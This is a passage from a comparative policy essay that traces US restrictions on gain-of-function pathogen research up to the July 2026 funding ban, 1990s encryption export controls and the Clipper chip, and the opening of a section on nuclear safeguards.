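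Within two days, in its *Implementation Update* of 7 May, the NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped taking applications for the work the order covered. In June it announced that it would terminate projects that met the definition if they were in countries of concern or countries with poor oversight, and suspend the rest. Grant holders had until 30 June, less than two weeks, to report any of their work that might qualify, as the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* noted.

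In July the agency suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 for tuberculosis research. An NIH deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Twelve of the tuberculosis awards fell under a clause about making a microbe resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common laboratory techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, persist through treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

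Tuberculosis was an odd target for rules meant to prevent pandemics. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, explains that the disease spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. The suspension of other projects puzzled scientists even more, because those projects studied human antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves.

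The NIH and its critics broadly agree on how the list grew but describe the events differently. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, said that Memoli had overruled the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they considered safe. According to the NIH's statement, which OncoDaily reposted in *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the director's office had asked staff at the infectious disease institute for every project that could potentially meet the definition. The statement says the staff drew up a list but "inappropriately" decided for themselves which projects met the definition, so Memoli told them to submit the full list. Using a full list to begin a short pause is defensible because it catches mistakes early, but it is much harder to defend once the pause has lasted a year.

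The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, arguing that the suspensions held back treatments and diagnostic tests and left the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025).

### What the policy of July 2026 prohibits

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it eight days later. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), no federal money may go to work on a biological agent (a microbe or toxin) if the work aims at any of seven outcomes, produces one or runs a substantial risk of doing so:

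1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules);
2. disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist the drugs or other measures that doctors and farmers use against it, or making it harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
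5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The bar applies only to research that could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Officials define these as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. This second condition is vaguer than the first, but it does most to limit the bar's scope, because the seven outcomes alone would cover a good deal of ordinary microbiology.

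The 2012 policy applied to 15 named agents and toxins, while the new one has no list and may cover any microbe or toxin that can cause disease, spoil food or water, or damage equipment. This avoids the kind of gap that appeared in Dutch export law, which covered H5N1 but not H7N9. But scientists must now assess every project at an institution that takes federal money for the life sciences, whatever microbe they use.

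The 2011 H5N1 experiments would almost certainly meet the definition, since both groups set out to make a bird virus spread among mammals. The reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which the advisory board had cleared for publication in 2005, might meet it too.

A project counts as only "potentially" dangerous if relevant experts would see a non-trivial chance of one of the outcomes. A scientist who proposes such a project must say so in writing. A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and benefits, and if an agency is considering the proposal, the file goes to a new government-wide review body. Its members are to come from fields such as molecular biology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. They must have no conflicts of interest, and the government will publish their names. They should normally give their recommendation within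 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.

This body has a narrower task than the reviewers of 2013 and 2017, who could approve an experiment that would make a virus more dangerous if they thought the knowledge was worth it. The new body checks that a project will not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and the scientist has to change the experiment to make sure of that. Although the policy is a flat prohibition, a footnote tells officials to weigh any contribution to vaccines and drugs against the possible harm, presumably when they decide whether the consequences are serious enough to meet the definition. The expected benefits of an experiment may therefore still affect whether it is prohibited.

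Anyone whose work may have gone beyond what the rules allow must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. An institution may also be held responsible for a violation by one of its scientists. The review body can audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raised no concern. Grant agreements will state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue those who obtain its money by deception.

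The policy allows purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy mentions the risks of AI in biology but does not ban its use there. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments. The exemption keeps a fast-growing field open, but it rests on the assumption that a dangerous design is fairly harmless until somebody builds it, which the editors who argued over the H5N1 papers were not confident was true.

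An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year, and the government "strongly" encourages it to prevent such work. A laboratory without federal funding receives the same encouragement but has no duty to report, though it is warned that ignoring the encouragement may count against any later application. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation.

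### What was in force by December 2026

Early reports gave different dates for the policy's start because it contains several deadlines, all counted from 20 July. The funding agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body. They had 120 days, until 17 November, to send guidance to research institutions, which is why CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected start. Government departments have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance on how each will apply the policy to its own programmes, and institutions have the same period to set up their review committees.

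The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had its own rules, and that it could then process them. In late November, after the 120 days had run out, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. At the start of December, the prohibition was federal policy, but the NIH did not yet have a process in place for funding borderline work again. The 40 projects from 2025 remained on hold, along with at least several that the agency had suspended since.

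### The argument over the bar

The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition of research that can endanger American lives. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he also praised its independent assessments. According to Huxiu, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work. The government justifies going beyond review by arguing that some experiments are never worth their risk. An experiment that could start a pandemic endangers people who never agreed to the risk and may never benefit, and no laboratory can rule out mistakes.

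ASM replied that the categories were so broad that halting the research they covered would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely. The government says the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or defences against biological weapons. This reassures companies testing vaccines more than it reassures basic scientists, because new drugs often start from studies of how microbes resist existing ones. The NIH suspended studies of that kind in 2025.

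Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). She also argued that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. The policy partly meets this objection. It does not count outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, and it requires a scientist who gets a dangerous result by surprise to stop and report it. But a scientist who fails to recognise such a result can lose funding for years, which gives university lawyers a reason to be cautious.

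Lipsitch's doubts carry particular weight because he had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade. He had cautiously supported the order in May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He told Reardon that the ways officials might apply the new policy ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Supporters can answer that the guidance will narrow the range and that a fixed list of pathogens would miss new ones, but the events of 2025 favour Lipsitch. The policy largely repeats the order's wording, and NIH staff and their deputy director produced different lists of projects when they worked from that wording.

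### Why review gave way to prohibition

The pandemic influenced US rules more than the accidents of 2014, which led to a pause and then to a review under which the work could resume. Some people still suspect that scientists engineered the virus, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Politicians could act without settling this question, because the mere possibility of a laboratory origin gave the public a vivid example of a risk that had previously been an epidemiologist's estimate.

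Yet the Biden administration responded to the same dispute in 2024 with more review. The Trump administration trusted the reviewers much less. Under the 2017 rules, the NIH chose which of its own projects to refer for review, and it had decided that the Wuhan studies did not need it. Critics thought the NIH was excusing its own projects from scrutiny. Senator Rand Paul had repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent overseer. The day after the policy came out, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who had run the NIH institute that funds much of the country's pathogen research. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reported that he declined to answer dozens of questions about the pandemic, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

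Distrust of self-review is a good reason to bring in an outside reviewer, as the new policy does, but a weaker reason to prohibit experiments, because the reviewer could judge each one on its merits. To justify the prohibition, the government must also believe that no experiment in the prohibited class is worth doing. The policy states this but includes no assessment of particular experiments to support it.

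Concern about deliberate misuse dominated the H5N1 debate in 2011 but had less influence on the rules that followed. The policy covers information that could help an attacker and keeps money away from hostile states, but most of the political pressure came from worries about accidents and doubts about the funders.

### Whether a funding bar is a halt

The funding bar ends a line of research for a university virologist who depends on NIH grants, just as a law would. It does not make the research illegal for a company that takes no federal money. A university with a private donor may also legally continue, but it must report the work and could lose its federal grants if it makes a mistake in the paperwork, and few universities are likely to risk that. Scientists abroad can continue with money from their own governments, although the United States encourages everyone to stop.

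The bar is therefore a halt for publicly funded American laboratories but a targeted control on the life sciences as a whole. It has no planned end, so it is not a moratorium like the pauses of 2012 and 2014. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but the bar stays in place unless they change it.

### The five questions applied to the US rules

In these years people worried more about careless laboratories than about terrorists, and after 2020 many also worried that the agency funding the work would overlook the danger. Officials therefore concentrated on the experiments themselves. The restrictions expanded from work on three kinds of virus in 2014 to work on any agent in 2026, but they always applied to federal spending.

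The government restricted gain-of-function research through federal funding, which worked well for universities but never covered private laboratories. It also gave whoever controlled the NIH the power to stop work that posed little danger. The government is now adding a control on materials. NIH guidance of November 2026, summarised by Harvard Medical School, requires grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. The same requirement will apply to benchtop synthesis machines from October 2027. Because these rules also depend on federal grants, they leave out the same private laboratories.

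Microbiologists, their professional societies and patients' advocates wanted the research to continue. They had little economic power, and the protection for essential medical products probably gave drug companies less reason to join them. A government that banned a profitable technology would face much stronger resistance.

Nobody is known to have misused a gain-of-function experiment before or after these rules, so there was no known misuse to reduce. Nobody can identify an accident the rules prevented, either. The harms are easier to see. About twenty tuberculosis projects have stood idle for more than a year, while the disease kills over a million people annually. Nobody can count the studies that scientists decided not to propose. In October 2026 the NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said contradicted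 the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Fouchier had defended his H5N1 experiments as a guide for people monitoring animals for the next pandemic virus, and the new restrictions limit some of that monitoring as well.

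## Export controls on cryptography in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the American government restricted the export of encryption by requiring licences. Withholding grants, its main way of restricting gain-of-function research, would have done little, because most encryption software came from companies and hobbyists who needed no federal money. For several years, the government made licences easier to get for companies that would give it a way to read encrypted messages. It abandoned most of this policy in January 2000, and critics of the 2026 restriction on two AI models have since cited that retreat as an argument against the restriction.

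Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, and a secret number, called a key. Anyone may know the algorithm, but only someone with the right key can easily turn the scrambled text back into the message.

### From controlling research to controlling sales

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes the government's codes and intercepts other countries' communications, had in practice a monopoly on strong encryption in the United States. Two developments ended that monopoly. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely over an open network. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on IBM's work, to protect its own unclassified data, and businesses used it too.

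The NSA first tried to restrain academic research on cryptography. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records that an NSA employee warned an engineers' institute that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford might break export law. The university consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The agency also imposed a secrecy order, later dropped, on a Wisconsin professor's patent application. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional, according to Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019). The NSA settled for inviting researchers to submit their papers for voluntary review before publication. It had received 25 by 1982, and over the years it asked for only a few changes.

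Diffie and the mathematician Susan Landau write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that officials soon saw that they could not control research but could still control which products people used.

### What officials feared

The intelligence agencies worried most about the volume of encrypted messages. Their equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether an intercepted message is worth recording. If few people encrypt, a computer can pick out the encrypted messages and save them for study. But as Froomkin (1996) pointed out in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, the important messages are hidden among the rest when most people encrypt. Even weak encryption would hide them if enough people used it.

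Police worried that encryption would defeat wiretaps. A classified 1992 FBI report, quoted by Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. Jarvis and Martin report that fear of terrorists was a main reason President Clinton, who took office in 1993, did not relax the rules as privacy campaigners had expected.

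In public, officials talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Diffie and Landau think this was misleading, because the United States aimed most of its interception at other countries, many of them friendly, and no official wanted to discuss that. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and defended its policy, later told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. Criminal use of encryption was therefore mostly a predicted problem, while the threat to foreign intelligence was more immediate.

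### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, almost all customers for cryptography were military, so the State Department put it on the US Munitions List alongside weapons. It stayed there long after banks and software companies had started using it. The Commerce Department ran a separate, less strict system for dual-use goods such as vehicles and copying machines.

The choice of list affected how easily a company could export. A company exporting a munition needed a licence for each sale that named the product and the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. Software companies sold through resellers and often did not know who the final customer was. Commerce officials had to consider whether a foreign buyer could get the same product elsewhere, but State Department officials did not, and no court could review the State Department's decision to list an item.

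Inside the United States, anyone could make, sell, import or use encryption of any strength. Americans could send encrypted messages abroad, since the rules covered only the encryption tools. But the government treated posting an encryption program on the internet as an export, and even explaining the technical details to a foreigner in an American classroom could count as an export. The National Research Council concluded, after talking to senior officials, that one main purpose of the controls was to delay the spread of strong cryptography worldwide.

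In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to give quick export approval to products that used either of two specified algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. Stronger products could be exported to banks and to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, but rarely to anyone else.

The export limit also affected American users. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A stronger version for the home market cost extra money, had to work with the weak one, and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. *Encryption Technology* (Nunno, 2001), a report for Congress, describes this as the administration's indirect way of influencing what Americans could buy without a law on domestic use.

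### What forty bits meant

If an encryption algorithm has no flaw, an attacker can do no better than try keys one by one. A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2^*n* possible keys, and on average the attacker finds the right one after trying about half of them.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, showed how fast such a search could go. It had built a machine from about 1,500 custom chips, for less than $250,000, that did nothing but test DES keys. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), it was testing 92.6 billion keys a second by the end of its first contest. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Dividing by 92.6 billion gives about 778,000 seconds, or nine days, for the whole search and four and a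 half days for an average one. The same sum for other key lengths gives the following:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 92.6 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 207,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.8 × 10^19 years |

(The last figure is about four billion times the age of the universe. In the contest itself the machine was lucky, and found the key in 56 hours after searching a quarter of the possibilities.)

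A fixed limit on key length becomes stricter as computers improve, because the keys it allows become easier to break. A 40-bit key was weak from the start. In 1992 a personal computer could break one in about a month. In January 1997 somebody broke one in three and a half hours, and by the summer of 1998 a machine like EFF's would have needed seconds.

The agencies were not happy with 40 bits either. A machine that took six seconds to find a key could read about 14,500 messages a day. That was plenty for a police investigation but a tiny share of the world's traffic, and the NSA wanted to sift the traffic as well as read particular messages. Diffie and Landau doubt that the 40-bit limit pleased anyone.

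Officials gave Congress much higher estimates of how long the longer keys would take to break. In June 1997 the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, told a House committee that a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need 7,000 years to break a 64-bit message. EFF estimated that twice the money would buy a machine twice as fast, so $3 million worth of its hardware would have taken less than three months. Much of the gap arises because a Cray is a general-purpose computer, but a foreign intelligence service would not have bought a Cray for the job. EFF said it built its machine to counter testimony of this kind.

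### The Clipper chip

While the export limit held, the government looked for a lasting way to let people have strong encryption that it could still read. The immediate cause was a device AT&T announced in 1992 that plugged into an ordinary phone and encrypted calls with DES. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and the government persuaded AT&T to use it, promising to buy a significant quantity of the phones. The White House announced the new system, the Clipper chip, in April 1993.

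Clipper used an 80-bit algorithm named Skipjack, which the NSA kept secret. It also used key escrow, a scheme in which the state holds a copy of each chip's key. It worked as follows:

1. The two phones agreed on a fresh key for the call.
2. Each chip sent a 128-bit block of data ahead of the conversation. The block contained the key for the call, locked with a second key unique to that chip, together with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to check that the block was genuine.
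3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call and the block, and read the serial number.
4. Two government agencies each held half of that chip's unique key. They gave the halves to the police, who combined them, unlocked the key for the call and decrypted the recording.

The receiving chip would not decrypt anything without a valid block, which was supposed to stop people from leaving the block out. Blaze found the weakness by experimenting on a related NSA device. The chip checked a block only by its 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks and test them on his own chip until one passed, which took about that many tries. Skipjack would then encrypt the call at full strength, and the police would find nothing useful in the block. Blaze wrote this up in April 1994 and sent a copy to the NSA, whose staff took it well. The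 *New York Times* reported the weakness before he could present the paper.

Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, call Matt Blaze's discovery of a flaw in Clipper the final death blow to the chip. The discovery certainly hurt the government's credibility, but a longer checksum would have made the flaw far harder to exploit, and officials kept promoting other forms of escrow until 1997. None of the participants Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought the discovery had been decisive.

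An older objection, that criminals had no reason to choose the one product the government had announced it could unlock, was harder to answer. According to Nunno, defenders of escrow conceded that strong encryption without it was already available, but said that few people used it and that later products with escrow would displace it. This was reasonable as long as most people used whatever encryption came with their phone or computer, but it depended on manufacturers cooperating, and AT&T was the only company that ever built a full product around the system. Two of the 320 public comments the government received on Clipper were favourable.

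### Bargaining over key recovery

In 1995 the government offered a softer version in which private companies would hold the keys. In 1996 it replaced the word "escrow", which had become unpopular, with "key recovery". It argued that businesses would want a spare key anyway in case they lost the original. This was plausible for stored files but less so for telephone calls, since few people need to recover the key to a call that has ended.

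In May 1996 a National Research Council panel delivered a study that Congress had requested. Many opponents of the government's policy expected the panel to support it, since several of its 16 members were former officials. Thirteen members had security clearances and could weigh the secret evidence. The panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the country. It recommended keeping export controls but relaxing them step by step, and letting companies export DES products easily. It called key escrow unproven and advised the government to experiment with it but not promote it aggressively. The panel said people could debate the subject adequately without classified information, which undercut officials who had asked the public to trust evidence they could not reveal.

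In November 1996, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control and gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy. Under the new rules, a company could export encryption with a key of any length if the product included key recovery. Without key recovery, it could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop a recovery system in that time, with renewal every six months if it showed progress. The controls kept much of their earlier strictness because Commerce did not have to consider whether comparable encryption was available abroad, as it did for other dual-use goods.

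More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on key recovery, though it is doubtful how many were sincere. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security and a member of the alliance, wrote in the *New York Times* in 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's whole lives. Kehl and colleagues record that in the same year a group of leading cryptographers, including Blaze and Diffie, reported that a recovery system on the scale the police wanted would be complex, expensive and less secure than encryption without one.

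The government dropped the bargain in September 1998 and let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. EFF had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier. In January 1999, as *Cracking DES* records, EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers broke another in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Customers abroad already wanted 128-bit encryption, which took no more computing power.

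### The Wassenaar terms and the rules of January 2000

American controls worked better if other countries had them too. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to stop controlling mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, but to review exports of anything stronger. This tightened controls for some members, since the earlier terms had exempted mass-market encryption software, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains. Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the Clinton administration.

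The Wassenaar Arrangement's agreement to control encryption exports did not last, because each member applied the control list at its own discretion. Many Europeans had just learned about Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies that monitored commercial communications, and suspected that its purpose was industrial espionage. Governments that had been divided over encryption came to agree that they needed more of it.

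On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop key length as the main test for encryption exports. The new rules came into force on 14 January 2000. After a one-time technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other customers outside government. They could also sell "retail" products, meaning those sold widely and not tailored to each buyer, to governments. If officials did not respond to a review request within thirty days, the company could ship.

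Several controls remained:

- Exports to seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism stayed off limits.
- Products outside the retail category still needed a licence for sale to most foreign governments.
- Products for protecting large communications networks could not qualify as retail.
- Companies had to report sales of products with keys longer than 64 bits to foreign buyers.
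- Programmers who published encryption source code (the human-readable text of a program) had to notify the government.

In June 2000 the European Union freed encryption trade among its members and close partners. The United States followed in July, removing most of its remaining limits on exports to 23 countries, including the distinction between government and private buyers. The controls that remained for other countries still made sense for an intelligence agency whose main targets are national communication systems. Diffie and Landau call the result a clever compromise.

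### Why the government gave way

Jarvis and Martin put this question to eleven participants, including officials from the White House, the NSA and the Commerce Department, and concluded that the industry's fear of losing foreign markets was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told them that by late 1997 the general feeling was that it was too late to contain encryption, so there was no reason to hold back American industry. William Reinsch, who ran export policy at the Commerce Department, said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption, the government preferred them to buy an American product that it knew something about.

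There was evidence of foreign suppliers. An industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993. A survey in 1997 found 656, from 29 countries, and another in June 1999 found more than 800, of which at least 167 used strong encryption. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had benefited from American policy. Estimates of the damage from the controls were much less reliable. The Economic Strategy Institute put the loss to the US economy at $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, but this included slower growth in other industries and savings that businesses would miss, and much of it depended on guesses about the internet's growth. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer until 1994, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim that foreigners would refuse products with escrow. He thought escrow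 might have been made to work commercially, but that nobody would have believed a market study by the NSA.

Microsoft paid for much of the lobbying against the export controls and supported the civil liberties groups that opposed them for other reasons. By 1999 Vice President Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. Online shopping had given ordinary voters a reason to care whether their credit card numbers were safe, and the armed forces, which wanted to save money by buying commercial software, needed that software to be secure.

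Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) played a smaller part than its fame suggests. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, released the free email encryption program in 1991, with keys far longer than the export limit, and copies quickly spread abroad. Customs began an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. In the meantime, MIT Press had published the source code as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily read, so anyone abroad could buy the book and scan in the program. The government did not challenge the publication. The episode was legally embarrassing, but PGP was so difficult to use that few people did. McConnell remembered it as "background noise" in the policy discussions.

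Three men tested the rules in court:

- Phil Karn, an engineer, asked in 1994 to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk with the source code printed in it. The State Department let the book go and classed the disk as a munition. A judge in Washington dismissed his case in 1996, calling the disk's export a political question.
- Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, which the First Amendment protects, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on it. She later ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's version.
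- Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, feared that teaching his own simple program to a class with foreign students would count as an export. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts in both Ohio and California held that encryption source code was protected speech and let the challenges proceed.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein because, according to *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier 1999), the rules gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and prevented courts from reviewing decisions. The judges limited their reasoning to source code that expresses ideas, but struck down the whole rule because it did not separate such code from other kinds. The court then agreed to a rehearing and withdrew the opinion, but before the rehearing took place the government issued the new rules and persuaded the court that the case was moot.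 As with Fouchier's H5N1 paper in the Netherlands, the litigation ended on procedural grounds and left the main question open, so no court finally settled whether a government may require a licence to publish a working program.

McConnell said that nobody raised the cases as an important factor in the policy papers he saw, while Richard George of the NSA called the rulings the main driver. McConnell was better placed to know what the White House considered, but he and most of the others were explaining why key escrow ended, around 1997. Their accounts are therefore weak evidence of whether the appeals court's ruling affected the announcement four months later. The timing, the special treatment of source code in the new rules and the government's eagerness to have the case declared moot suggest that the ruling had some effect, at least on the form of the retreat.

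Congress probably affected the timing of the administration's decision to relax the controls. A bill to free encryption exports had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House, and had passed through five committees, although two had rewritten it to keep the controls. By changing the rules itself, the administration kept the power to change them back, which it would have lost if the bill had become law.

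### The delay and its price

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, judge that the controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of their fifty years. For much of that time, however, few foreigners wanted cryptography, so a company in 1950 lost almost nothing by being unable to export it. The 1990s were the real test, and big manufacturers did ship weak encryption or none for most of that decade, when much of the internet was taking shape. The controls were only one cause of the delay, since security is also hard to build into a system and is useful only when nearly everyone has it.

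The amount of intelligence gained from the delay is secret. The National Research Council panel members with security clearances apparently thought the controls had some value, because they advised relaxing them gradually instead of ending them. The agencies' later behaviour also suggests they had lost something they valued. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a long NSA effort to defeat internet encryption, including by inserting weaknesses into commercial products. One of them, from 2010, dated the effort to the previous decade, which would mean it started around the time the controls ended. Jarvis and Martin think the agencies may have turned to secret methods because they had lost the public argument.

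Software still supported the weak keys after the policy that had required them ended. In the 1990s companies had built weak encryption into their products for foreign customers, and many engineers never removed it. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this export-grade encryption. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a method of encryption. In FREAK, an attacker who could interfere with the connection forced the browser to accept a 512-bit key for RSA, a public-key system. RSA keys have to be much longer than DES keys because an attacker can break them by factoring a number, which is easier than trying every key. In 1999 it took a team about 300 computers and seven months to factor a 512-bit number. By 2015 it took hours, and the attacker could then read passwords and other private data. Logjam similarly tricked the browser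 and website into using export-length keys.

The flaw affected Apple and Android devices and, by one estimate, hundreds of thousands or millions of websites, long after companies were free to use strong keys. Kehl and colleagues, who campaign for strong encryption, call both flaws a direct result of the split between domestic and export versions. Engineers who left the old code in place for 15 years share the blame, but they would have had nothing to remove if the government had not rewarded companies for building it. The known harm is potential exposure, and it is much less clear how many people lost data as a result.

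### A technology that protects its user

Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, unlike a bomb or an altered virus, which harms people directly. A criminal who encrypts his messages still has to commit the crime by some other means, and the police can still follow him, search his house, question his friends or find out whom he calls. Diffie and Landau note that there was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which came less than two years after the liberalisation. A senator proposed new controls a few weeks after the attacks, but he found no support in Congress or the administration and quietly dropped the proposal.

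Limiting the key length of an encryption product exposes everyone who uses it, including the government's own citizens, whereas keeping plutonium away from the public makes no one less safe. Virologists claimed that the H5N1 experiments would also protect people, but that protection depended on surveillance and vaccines that might never come, while a longer key protects a bank customer immediately.

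Baker disputes that the outcome was harmless. He told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA had been right, that criminals and terrorists now misuse mass-market encryption, and that the worst consequences are still to come. He gave no figures, and the harms he describes are hard to count because they are largely failed investigations. Even if he is right, the harms came slowly enough for governments to reconsider, which is a reason to be careful about using the case to argue for relaxing controls on technologies whose misuse could kill many people at once.

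### The five questions applied to encryption

The agencies worried about foreign governments, terrorists and criminals mainly because they wanted to intercept their communications. Deterrence did not apply, since no one could credibly threaten a foreign ministry with retaliation for keeping its messages private.

The U.S. government restricted the sale and transfer of encryption tools abroad. It did not restrict domestic use or, after the 1970s, most academic publication. A 1992 FBI report called for a ban on encryption that the police could not read, but nobody seriously tried to get Congress to pass one. The administration settled for export rules partly because they were already in place, so the case is weak evidence that officials thought targeted controls were sufficient.

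Large software companies were the chokepoint for controlling encryption. Baker said that the NSA knew criminals could write their own encryption and did not much mind, because it expected amateurs and small firms to make mistakes it could exploit. It wanted to keep good encryption out of products made by companies with more than $10 million a year in revenue, which were few, easy to identify and dependent on foreign sales. The chokepoint weakened as foreign competitors appeared and as programmers around the world began jointly writing free software, which had no manufacturer for the government to license.

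Software companies, banks, online shops and privacy campaigners all wanted strong encryption, and eventually parts of the government did too. Together they had far more money and voter support than the virologists did.

Nobody has shown publicly that the controls prevented a crime or an attack. They probably kept a good deal of foreign traffic readable for some years, but they also reduced companies' sales and weakened security for ordinary people. The government relaxed the controls because these harms kept growing, though its officials never concluded that their original fear was mistaken.

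## Nuclear power under international safeguards

American officials could only delay the spread of encryption programs because anyone could copy them at no cost. Nuclear bombs are easier to control because they need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants can make and inspectors can weigh. Since the 1950s governments have relied on this to let nuclear power spread without giving every country with a reactor a bomb. More than 400 power reactors now run in about 30 countries, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. The IAEA uses accounting, inspection and surveillance, together known as safeguards, to watch for diversion, the removal of nuclear material from declared peaceful use.

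### The overlap between power and weapons

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and only about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the percentage by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges, which gradually separate the two kinds because uranium-235 is slightly lighter. The same centrifuges can make bomb material if the operator keeps running the gas through them.

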